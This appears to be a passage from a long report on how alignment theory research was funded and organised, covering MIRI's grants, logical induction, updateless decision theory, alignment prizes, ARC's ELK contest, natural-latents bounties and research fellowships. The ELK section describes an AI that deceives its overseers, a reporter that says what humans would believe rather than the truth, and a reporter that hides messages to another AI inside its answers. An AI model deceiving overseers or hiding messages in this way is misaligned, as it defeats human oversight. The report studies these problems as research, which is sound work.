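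Open Philanthropy then awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes this as by far the largest contribution it had received. The grant covered about half of MIRI's planned budget, on condition that MIRI could raise the rest elsewhere. Open Philanthropy said it renewed its support sooner than expected mainly because of the new review and because it had since made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of the research overall, but thought there was now a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2019).

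The first review was therefore fairly accurate about the papers but a poor guide to what would come next. Nobody who read the two papers separately could easily have seen that combining their goals would lead to a better definition. If Open Philanthropy had reviewed only finished papers and refused to fund MIRI, it would have missed the best reason to support this work. Funders should still take bad reviews seriously, because most unimpressive papers don't lead to anything important. A small first grant, followed by a new review once the main result was written up, seems to have been a sensible compromise.

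The later review is also limited as evidence, because it was the opinion of one person, who already cared about AI safety, and Open Philanthropy did not publish it with its decision. The review is stronger evidence that logical induction was good research than that it would help with alignment.

### Uses of logical induction up to 2026

In *New paper* (2016), MIRI hoped that logical induction would help with decision theory, game theory and learning what people want. For example, an AI that sees someone make a losing chess move should not conclude that the person wanted to lose. It needs a model of a person who knows the rules but hasn't worked out all their consequences, and a logical inductor is an idealised model of such a reasoner.

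The documented uses of logical induction have so far been mostly theoretical or explanatory. The original researchers published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in 2017. An online index of posts on logical induction includes Garrabrant's 2020 post on how simple algorithms predict their own behaviour, and introductions by Mark Xu in 2021 and Alex Flint in 2022. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restates its definitions within a broader study of betting on claims that nobody can settle.

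In September 2026 Levine recommended logical induction to mathematicians as a tool for thinking about cooperation between AI agents. FairBot relies on proofs, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may have to act before it can find a proof. A logical inductor could estimate the probability that the program will cooperate, and the estimate would improve as the agent proved more facts about the program. The algorithm is still too slow for practical use, but Levine's example gives mathematicians outside MIRI a precise definition to work with.

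## Online forums, prizes and bounties in alignment theory

Garrabrant and Demski met through LessWrong, a forum where anyone can post, before doing the work that led to logical induction. The Polymath projects had shown that an open group can make progress on a well-posed problem. Alignment researchers have also worked in the open on problems without agreed definitions, first through forum discussions and later by offering prizes and bounties.

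### Updateless decision theory

On March 19, 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle on LessWrong called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $1. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player $100, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid after tails. The puzzle asks whether the player should pay once the coin has landed tails. The usual version, on LessWrong's wiki, uses $100 and $10,000, which doesn't change the argument.

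A player who would pay after tails wins $100 half the time and loses $1 half the time, which averages $49.50 a game. A player who would refuse gets nothing either way. Before the toss, it is better to be someone who would pay, but after tails, paying loses a dollar and gains nothing. According to LessWrong, a player following either of the two most common decision theories would refuse at that point, despite seeing the value of agreeing beforehand. An AI that followed either theory would have a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, which is risky.

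The puzzle attracted 299 comments on LessWrong. One commenter spent four hours trying to formalise an answer and failed. People kept citing Yudkowsky's unpublished theory of such problems, although nobody else could read it. Wei Dai, a programmer known for work in cryptography, saw little hope that it would be published soon. In August, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) combined ideas from the forum with some new ones.

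Dai treats the agent as a program, S, and the world as a larger program that runs S. When S receives an input, such as "the coin landed tails", it considers how the world-program would run for each possible output and chooses the output with the best average result. In counterfactual mugging, S's answer to "tails" determines both whether the player pays after tails and what the predictor foresees after heads. S therefore weighs the $100 against the $1 and pays. S still counts the heads case after seeing tails, which is why the approach was later named updateless decision theory (UDT). *Timeline of decision theory* points out that Dai's post did not yet use that name.

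Dai checked that the method, which does not update on evidence, still gives the usual answers to ordinary questions. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone takes out a red one. A Bayesian lowers the probability that the next ball is red from 5/10 to 4/9. A program whose predictions maximize its average score over all possible orders of the balls also gives 4/9, because its prediction after a red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red.

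A commenter on the post suggested asking what the agent's creator would write in a giant table that gave the best output for every possible input. In February 2010 Dai made a similar change to fix a bug in the first version of UDT, which chose the output for each input separately. Suppose two copies of an agent, one labelled 1 and the other 2, win a prize only if one says A and the other says B. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer A to B unless it knows what copy 2 will say, and copy 2 has the same difficulty. An agent that chooses a whole table at once can pick "1 says A, 2 says B".

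McAllister (2011) wrote out the corrected version formally. For every possible table f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum covers every way E that the world might go, U(E) is the value of E, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it follows f. It finds the best table once and then looks up its input there.

The hardest part is knowing M, which requires the agent to judge what follows logically from its own choice, usually without being able to prove it. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this and called logical uncertainty an open problem. Garrabrant and Demski later worked on the same problem.

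Forum users took eleven months to get from the puzzle to the corrected definition. MIRI's 2014 research guide linked to Dai's post, although participants in MIRI's September 2013 workshop had still been trying to formalise UDT. This is better evidence that the open format helps with finding the question and fixing the definition than anything in the Polymath record. But Dai wrote both the definition and the correction, so the other users mainly contributed puzzles, objections and an audience.

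### Two forums for researchers

LessWrong covers many subjects besides mathematics, and in 2015 MIRI opened agentfoundations.org for technical notes on its research problems. Anyone could read the site, but only members could post freely. The AI Alignment Forum, which is run by the LessWrong team, replaced it in 2018 and covers all kinds of alignment research. Members' posts there also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, so a limited group can talk among themselves and still get criticism from outsiders. Non-members post on LessWrong, and moderators can copy the best of these posts to the Alignment Forum.

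### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev announced a $5,000 prize, funded by Paul Christiano, for new ideas about aligning AI smarter than people (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017). The ideas could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and entrants had to post them publicly, at any length. The organisers warned that they would judge entries subjectively and that Christiano would make the final decision.

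They eventually ran four rounds. The table uses LessWrong's figures, and the last column divides the prize money by the number of entries.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money | Money per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (late 2017) | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 (early 2018) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 (to mid-2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 (late 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

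The first round went so well that Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the prize money. They gave the top award to Garrabrant for "Goodhart Taxonomy", which classifies the ways optimising a stand-in for a goal can go wrong. About a fifth of it had been in Garrabrant's drafts for months, and Garrabrant thought it would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy, another winner, said the same of a later essay setting out a "learning-theoretic" research agenda. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt an essay suited this prize. ALTER, a research organisation, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to that agenda by October 2023, with a possible job for the winner.

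In the fourth round, Demski and Garrabrant won $7,500 for *Embedded Agency*, and Dai won one of the smaller prizes. Mowshowitz and Slepnev then ended the contest in *Announcement* because fewer people entered each round.

One of the organisers explained in the comments that the novelty had worn off and that nobody would do good work just for a chance at $5,000. Prestige would attract people more, but the organisers had none to offer. The table supports the view that the amount of money was not the main problem, since entries fell by three quarters while the money per entry rose fivefold.

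Another explanation, from Alexander Turner, who shared first place in the last round, was that about 30 people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment may have tried early on and given up because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with. Other readers complained that the prizes mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway. In the first round, four of the six winners already belonged to MIRI or the Foundational Research Institute.

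Another commenter replied that rewarding established researchers wastes money at first but can become worthwhile once newcomers trust that the prizes will continue and plan months of work around them. The organisers never tested this, because they announced only one round at a time.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ran its own contest in early 2022, on a much more definite problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. These could include letting a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the trick somehow,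 since it forecasts the video correctly. The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to use this knowledge and answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method, training the reporter on easy cases where people can tell what happened, could produce either of two very different reporters, because both would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

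Christiano and colleagues approach the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation where it would produce the wrong reporter. The builder then has to show that the situation is implausible or propose another method. One good counterexample defeats a method, even if the situation is unlikely to arise, so researchers quickly learn when an idea fails. Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard.

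In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder by proposing methods. A method won at least $5,000 if it withstood every counterexample ARC had already described, even if ARC could think of a new one. The top prize, $50,000, was for a promising method that ARC had not considered. ARC also encouraged "dumb questions" because it wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute.

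One winning proposal, by Sam Marks, starts from a series of robberies in which the thief raises a screen showing a fake video faster each time: in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the film and nobody can see it happen. Very little changes in the vault between the last robbery that people can spot and the first that they can't, so the direct translator's answers barely change, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed.

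ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would have to change sharply as well, so the penalty on sharp changes could favour a dishonest reporter.

Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers were useful to a second AI. ARC replied that the reporter could hide messages to the second AI in the wording of its answers. When entrants blocked that, ARC suggested that the reporter could hide the messages in its answers about things the camera can't show.

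*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The largest prizes awarded were $20,000, less than the top prize on offer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but that most explored approaches ARC had already considered. The proposals were more similar than ARC had expected, and fewer than twenty types of idea covered about 90% of them. This similarity is weak evidence that the ideas were right, because the entrants had all read the same report, which set out ARC's own attempts. People who start from one organisation's description of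 a problem may explore the approaches it suggests more thoroughly without finding very different ones.

None of the proposals solved the problem. The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. The organisation described this formalisation as an open problem central to its approach.

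### The natural latents bounties

In spring 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of an exact conjecture about natural latents, which are part of Wentworth's theory of abstraction.

Take a coin of unknown bias. Let X₁ be the results of 500 tosses, X₂ the results of 500 more, and Λ the bias. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Either batch alone also reveals nearly as much about the bias as both together. A variable with these two properties is a **natural latent**. Its error is at most ε if

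- I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,
- I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε,
- I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where I(A; B | C) is the amount that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted a latent that each batch also determines, at least approximately. The exact bias does not meet this condition, because 500 tosses can show that it is about 0.6 but not what its tenth decimal place is. Rounding the bias to one decimal place makes it much easier to determine. But if the rounding is too coarse, the first batch again contains information about the second that the rounded number leaves out. They conjectured that whenever a natural latent with a small error exists, so does one that each batch nearly determines, with an error only a few times larger.

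Several readers tried to prove the conjecture. One posted an approach but left others to finish it because it would take too much work. Another got stuck on the simplest case, two tosses of one coin. A third used AI models to help search for counterexamples by computer, and corrected a claim after another reader questioned it. Wentworth and Lorell also offered a bounty on a related problem, and had to clarify what they meant by an "approximately deterministic function" after the point came up twice.

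Nobody had won the bounty after four months. In August, Wentworth and Lorell, who had worked on little else during that time, closed it and published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

Alfred and Jeremy, working on a Dovetail project, were about to try for the bounty when the proof came out, so they studied it instead, hoping to improve its bound. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure. *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell's overhaul of an earlier paper, already relied on the result, so they had to add a note that the problem was still open. A new proof appeared on August 11, 2026, in a sequel to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

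The bounty did not produce a proof, but public discussion of the problem helped with checking. If Wentworth and Lorell had written their proof in Lean, the software would have rejected the bad step before anyone relied on it.

### Vague and precise calls

The natural latents conjecture was exact, so two outsiders could show that the proof was wrong, and its authors had to accept that it was. Nobody could have refuted an entry to the AI Alignment Prize so decisively, because Christiano was only judging which ideas seemed most valuable. Entrants to ARC's contest could check their own work against its list of counterexamples, but ARC still had to make what it called "many fuzzy judgment calls", and its standards shifted slightly during the contest.

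ARC received 197 proposals, while only a handful of people worked publicly on the natural latents conjecture. An exact conjecture in information theory probably puts off people without the right training, but ARC also paid out more than 500 times as much as Wentworth and Lorell offered. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in participation was due to the wording of the problems and how much to the money.

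Vague calls seem more useful at the earliest stage. "Goodhart Taxonomy" and *Embedded Agency* mostly sort and name problems, and nobody could have asked for them precisely without first doing much of that work. Wentworth and Lorell could offer a bounty for a proof only after they worked out the definitions themselves.

### Readable posts and new recruits

A common complaint about forums is that readers reward posts that are easy to read over slow, difficult work. An example from the second round of the AI Alignment Prize seems to support this. Garrabrant entered four posts in a comment below the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, and listed them by karma, LessWrong's measure of readers' votes. The order was the exact reverse of Garrabrant's own ranking of how important their insights were. Garrabrant wondered whether important insights are harder to communicate.

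But Garrabrant chose these four posts because no other post beat any of them on both measures. Posts chosen this way always rank in opposite orders on the two measures, because a post that ranked below another on both would have been left out. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the comparison about how readers vote.

Better evidence comes from another reader, who wished they had commented more on the first round's entries but found them so long and serious that each seemed to need a solid chunk of time. Researchers who want quick responses therefore have a reason to write something shorter. Kosoy's essay also shows that a prize can draw a mathematician away from proving theorems for a while, although Kosoy later thought the time was well spent.

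Defenders of forums can reply that forums find people no institution would have looked for. One LessWrong user started working on alignment because of the prize and guessed that it signaled that "Serious Real Researchers" wanted ideas from amateurs. Dai and Garrabrant both first contributed to agent foundations through forum posts, and they did more for the field than most of the people MIRI invited to its workshops. Such cases are rare and easy to remember, and nobody has counted the people who posted for a while and left. Even so, a forum costs very little to run, so it needs to find only a few such people to be worthwhile.

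Forums and prizes are much less able to give these people time. Turner told Mowshowitz and Slepnev's readers that the winning third-round work took five to ten hours a week, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules. Even after winning again, Turner had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant.

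## Paid individual research in agent foundations

Turner had ideas but little paid time to work on them, and occasional prizes did not give him more. A few researchers in agent foundations have had years of paid time. Garrabrant was on MIRI's staff until 2024, Kosoy developed a single research agenda partly as MIRI research, and Wentworth has worked independently on grants. Many newcomers instead enter the field through mentored fellowships of about three months.

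### Garrabrant and the problem of loops

Garrabrant stayed at MIRI for almost eight more years after the paper on logical induction. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant told Filan that much of the work of at least the previous three years had gone into the problem that decisions seem to involve loops. A chess player's forecast of the opponent's reply influences the player's move, and the move influences the reply. In a diagram of these influences, one might also draw an arrow from the reply back to the forecast if the forecast is accurate. The arrows then form a circle, which the standard causal diagrams developed by Judea Pearl do not allow.

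Garrabrant suspected that such loops appear when people confuse a variable with a rough copy of it, here the actual reply and the player's picture of the reply. Pearl's diagrams have difficulty separating the two because the original often completely determines the rough copy. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their average, and Z the average plus some random noise. If we know Y, learning X adds no information about Z. Since X determines Y, learning Z also adds no information about Y if we already know X. No causal diagram can represent both facts and also show that Z depends on X and Y.

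Garrabrant's first framework, in 2020, was Cartesian frames. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) defines a frame as a set A of things the agent can do, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. If someone can take an umbrella or leave it, and it may rain or stay dry, the frame is a table of four worlds. Earlier models assumed an agent with fixed inputs and outputs. In a Cartesian frame, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation, as MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) explains. Garrabrant also used frames to describe agents that are parts of other agents, but later judged that frames mostly failed to capture time. The next framework, finite factored sets, was meant to capture time better.

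### Two coins and their exclusive-or

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts with a finite set of possible outcomes and asks which variables are basic. A **factorisation** is a set of questions about the outcomes, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one outcome.

Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, HH, HT, TH and TT. Suppose A is the result of the first toss, B is the result of the second, and M is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. A and B form a factorisation. So do A and M, because each combination of their values fits only one outcome. For example, only HT has heads first and coins that differ. B and M form a third factorisation, and the only other one is the single question of which of the four outcomes occurred.

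Suppose that A and B are the basic factors. The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it:

- h(A) = {A}
- h(B) = {B}
- h(M) = {A, B}

Two variables are **orthogonal** if their histories share no factor, so A and B are orthogonal, but neither is orthogonal to M. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so both tosses come before their exclusive-or.

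An observer can sometimes work out from probabilities which variables are basic. Suppose the first coin lands heads 60% of the time and the second 90%. The coins then match 90% of the time when the first is heads but only 10% of the time when it is tails, so A and M are not independent. They match 60% of the time when the second is heads and 40% when it is tails, so B and M are not independent. A and B are independent, and if this is not a coincidence, the observer can reason as follows.

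1. A and B are orthogonal, so h(A) and h(B) have nothing in common.
2. B and M together determine A, so every factor in h(A) is in h(B) or h(M). None of them is in h(B), so all of them are in h(M).
3. By the same argument, all of h(B) is in h(M). Since B can vary, h(B) is not empty, so h(M) is strictly larger than h(A).

So A and B both come strictly before M. The observer has inferred this order in time without a clock and without choosing in advance which variables to study.

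If both coins are fair, every pair of the three variables is independent. But the pairs can't all be orthogonal, because h(A) would then have to lie inside h(M) and share nothing with it. So at least one of these independences is a coincidence that would disappear if the coins were biased. Garrabrant's main theorem rules out such coincidences. It states that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

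The same structure partly answers an old puzzle about which concepts are more basic than others. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and is called "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. If colour and number are independent, they come before bleenness, just as the tosses come before their exclusive-or. Colour is then more basic than bleenness in a precise sense.

Garrabrant also tried out a definition of observation. An agent observes an event if its choice can't affect whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, its choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. In counterfactual mugging, the player's choice after tails affects the payment after heads, so by this definition the player does not observe the coin. This makes it clearer why a player might pay even after seeing tails.

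The mathematics seems to have been new. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list the number of factorisations for sets of each size (a set of eight elements, for example, has 1,681). The theory still covers only finite sets, and Garrabrant did not know whether a computer could always decide which conclusions about time follow from a given list of independences.

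Other researchers, including some who had no part in inventing the definitions, have made modest use of both frameworks. The 2024 paper restated finite factored sets as factored space models, in language closer to ordinary statistics. Garrabrant had five co-authors, including Eisenstat and researchers at universities in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Copenhagen. They proved that the theory generalises the main theorem about which independences a causal diagram implies. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses Cartesian frames as its basic model of an agent.

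### Kosoy and infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's work also took years to develop. The learning-theoretic agenda, which applies the mathematics of learning from data to questions about agents and alignment, came three years after Kosoy's first MIRI workshop in 2015. In 2020 MIRI named infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, one of its two most interesting pieces of public work that year. Kosoy and Appel also published a paper on "optimal polynomial-time estimators" in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, apparently the finished version of the draft that Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016.

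An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses that each describe its whole environment, and the usual guarantees that it will learn assume that one of them is true. An agent that is part of a larger world can't meet this condition, because the true description won't fit inside it. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, suppose that every second digit in a stream is 0 and that the other digits follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. The hypothesis "every second digit is 0" is the set of all probability distributions consistent with it. The agent can learn that every second digit is 0 without committing to a distribution over the other digits.

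An agent with such a set prepares for the worst member of it. In the simplest version, it chooses the policy π that gives

max over π of (min over μ in H of E(U)),

where H is the set of distributions and E(U) is the average value of the result if the agent follows π and μ is the true distribution. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads is between 40% and 70%. It can take $5.50 for certain or a bet that pays $10 on heads. The bet could be worth as little as $4 on average, so the agent takes the $5.50. A Bayesian who put the probability at 60% would value the bet at $6 and accept it.

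MIRI thought the framework was promising mainly because it seemed to apply to many problems, including decision theory, self-reference and the combination of probability with logic. ALTER (2024), which had offered the prize for work on Kosoy's agenda, reported new research on an infra-Bayesian interpretation of quantum physics and a study of "infra-Bayesian haggling" by participants in MATS, a mentored programme for newcomers. People on short programmes can evidently add to a theory that took someone else years to develop, though these examples come from people already working on the agenda.

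### Wentworth and natural abstractions

Wentworth wants to explain why different people, and perhaps AI systems, use the same concepts. The hypothesis behind natural abstractions is that the world makes some summaries much more useful than others, so different minds will tend to find the same ones. Natural latents, the variables in the bounty described earlier, are an exact version of this idea. A simple theorem shows why two minds might agree:

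If X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and each of them alone determines Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two newspaper reports of a football match that both say who won, and let Λ′ be the winner. Suppose Λ accounts for everything the reports have in common, so that someone who knows Λ learns nothing about one report from the other. Then Λ must determine who won. If someone who knew Λ were still unsure who won, they could find out from one report and so learn something about the other.

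If two minds each have a variable that meets both conditions, then by the theorem each variable determines the other, so anyone who knows one can translate it into the other. Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell needed to know how much the errors could grow.

This work also took a long time. Wentworth was posting on related questions at MIRI's 2019 writing day, and the new proof of the conjecture behind the bounty appeared in August 2026. Besides Lorell, Wentworth now has another full-time collaborator, a software engineer who used to work at MIRI. The best evidence of outside interest is that Eisenstat extended the theory despite disagreeing with parts of its philosophy. Long support gave Wentworth and Lorell time to work out their first proof, but no one noticed that it was wrong until outsiders could read it.

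### MIRI's private research

MIRI's decision to keep most of its results private was a rough test of what happens when other people can't read the work. In 2017 it began a new line of research, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, alongside its work on agent foundations. The researchers wanted an alternative to the methods that train today's neural networks, so that people could understand and direct the resulting AI. They wrote software to test their intuitions, which meant MIRI could employ engineers as well as mathematicians. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would from then on stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them.

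Soares gave several reasons for this policy. A better understanding of how minds work might help people build dangerous AI, and it was hard to predict which insights would. Researchers who knew this tended to avoid ideas they had not yet judged safe to share, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time and seemed to benefit few of them. Soares compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. He added that early work in a science had often come from people working alone or far from colleagues.

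MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit researchers and get useful criticism, and donors would find it harder to judge the work. For example, Soares reported having stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling" problem, which is about trusting successors, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Readers could not check the solution until the paper came out.

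Two years later, in MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders can't help answer this because they have not seen the research. A failed public project at least shows other people what to avoid, as several of the Polymath projects did.

Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since MIRI as a whole spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI, 2024). A MIRI employee commenting in a personal capacity on the organization's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) called the agent-foundations team a "slam dunk". The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

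Researchers with the same employer did the public and private work during overlapping periods, so comparing the two is more informative than most such comparisons. Outsiders can use and criticise Cartesian frames, finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism. But the private project was also much more ambitious and needed a team of engineers, so secrecy may not have caused its failure.

Demski, who worked at MIRI during this period, thought secrecy slowed the research down. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that private work lacks the feedback public work gets, and acknowledges that some people at MIRI disagreed. Demski also never understood how a private breakthrough was supposed to affect the outside world. This is one person's impression, but Demski had done both private and public research.

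### What happened to the agent-foundations team

MIRI maintained its agent-foundations team in 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it, then turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2023, a change it explained in a strategy update. At the end of June 2024 the team, including Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this kind of research could make enough progress before AI became too dangerous. MIRI praised the team's work but decided against giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as a separate group.

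Long support can therefore end for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of the research. Demski lost much of the first half of 2024 to the discussions that led to this decision, and then spent more time looking for jobs and grants. A little over a month after losing the job, Demski had no funding and had opened a Patreon page so that readers could fund the research directly. One reader pointed out that a full salary would take hundreds of supporters at the highest level then offered. A researcher who relies on one organisation for many years needs its leaders to keep believing in the work, or at least to give plenty of notice when they stop.

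Demski planned to keep studying when one intelligence can trust another, but to publish more of the work and hold some research calls in public.

### Fellowships of three months

Dovetail, the research group led by Altair, ran a mentored fellowship in the winter of 2024–25. Altair received 14 applications and accepted three people, who joined someone from an earlier project. The four fellows earned $25 an hour. By mid-February they had worked about 1,000 hours in total, which used about $24,000 of a $60,000 grant. In three months they produced no papers, but they wrote four posts explaining existing research, two with small original results and two with ideas they had not yet formalised.

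In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair concludes that newcomers need about three months to catch up. The same thing had happened with a different group in the earlier project. Altair thought that useful results one could explain to others generally took longer than that in agent foundations, and extended the fellowship by four months. If catching up takes three months, a seven-month fellowship leaves four months for research and a two-year one leaves 21, so a funder who pays for about three times as much time can get about five times as much research from the same person.

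Altair also took some of the blame. The fellows each chose their own project, so they collaborated less, and Altair could not keep up with the technical details of all four projects. He thought some fellows would have been just as happy working together. They eventually organised meetings to read papers, including those on natural latents and factored space models.

Dovetail's later work has been more substantial. Its researchers found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof and have recently extended a theorem that general agents contain world models. Roughly, the original theorem is that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, someone can recover a model of its environment by studying its choices. It applies to agents regardless of their internal structure, so it is the kind of result Altair had hoped for.

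PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) ran a larger programme in the summer of 2022. It lasted 12 weeks and paired 20 fellows from fields such as physics, neuroscience and philosophy with 14 mentors in AI alignment. To help the fellows catch up, PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group beforehand. The organisers judged that at least six to ten fellows made interesting progress, and they counted three to five lasting collaborations. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered the programme at least as good a use of their time as the alternatives.

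The organisers' main criticism was that fellows wrote up too little of their progress for others to read before the programme ended. They suspected that academic habits were partly responsible, because fellows aimed for papers when they could have written shorter forum posts. Altair, in contrast, thought researchers around LessWrong published too few papers. Both may be right, since posts get criticism faster, while papers are better for reaching people outside the field. PIBBSS planned to give fellows more help with writing and considered a separate programme of six months or more for people who could already work independently.

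The Iliad Fellowship of autumn 2026 also lasted three months and offered mentored research in applied mathematics for alignment. Iliad scheduled it to start alongside a four-week taught introduction, and fellows could attend the lectures. Iliad selected fellows mainly for mathematical strength, which could shorten the time they needed to catch up, though it is too early to judge by results. The lectures can teach fellows the existing definitions, but probably not much about how to find better ones.

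### Freedom and feedback

The case for giving researchers years of freedom rests largely on Garrabrant's sequence of frameworks. His definition of Cartesian frames failed at one of its main purposes, and he found a better one about a year later. A three-month fellowship is too short to discover that a definition is wrong and replace it. Kosoy's and Wentworth's main ideas also came out of questions they had been working on for some time.

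But years of independent research often produce much less. Altair still had no result after three years and was openly unsure whether the reason was a lack of ability. Going years without a result is a normal risk in a field like this, and those years would be hard to distinguish from the early years of a success. Selection effects hide how often this happens. Economists have compared long grants with more ordinary ones in biomedicine, but there is no similar comparison for agent foundations.

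None of the three worked in isolation, which weakens the objection that long support isolates researchers. Garrabrant had colleagues at MIRI, Kosoy worked with Appel, and Wentworth worked with Lorell. Even the private team found that more contact helped. During the pandemic, MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small rural groups and reported getting feedback faster. They also said that the biggest change of direction from this period was giving up the research they had begun in 2017.

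Being hard to read is a more serious problem. Colleagues who share an employer and a vocabulary can all miss the same mistake, and outsiders won't find it if learning the theory would take them months. Finite factored sets took three years to reappear in a form closer to ordinary statistics. Funders could pay someone other than the original researcher to write this kind of restatement sooner. Fellows on short programmes are well suited to this because they have to learn the material anyway, which is why Altair had its fellows write explanations.

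A funder could sensibly start by paying for a few months of mentored work, extend the funding for people who do well, and offer the best of them several years. The funder would then see how someone thinks before making a large commitment, as MIRI did with the people it met at workshops. During those years, the researcher should probably publish short accounts of unfinished definitions, including those that fail. If an idea seems too dangerous to publish, the researcher can still show it to a few critics outside the organisation.

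## Measured effects of meetings, distance, team size and long funding

Nobody can know what Garrabrant would have done without MIRI, or what the Princeton group would have written if its members had stayed at home. But in larger fields, economists and sociologists of science have compared researchers who met, lived near each other or received long grants with similar researchers who did not. Their samples range from a few hundred people to tens of millions of papers. The studies mostly measure co-authorship, citations and grant applications, and a good definition may take years to affect any of these.

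### A cancelled conference

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to begin on August 30, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin could identify who would have attended. In *Lost in the Storm*, they compared what these people went on to write with what participants in the previous three meetings wrote. They used the Midwest Political Science Association's meetings, which went ahead every year, to account for general trends. The data cover 17,467 academics.

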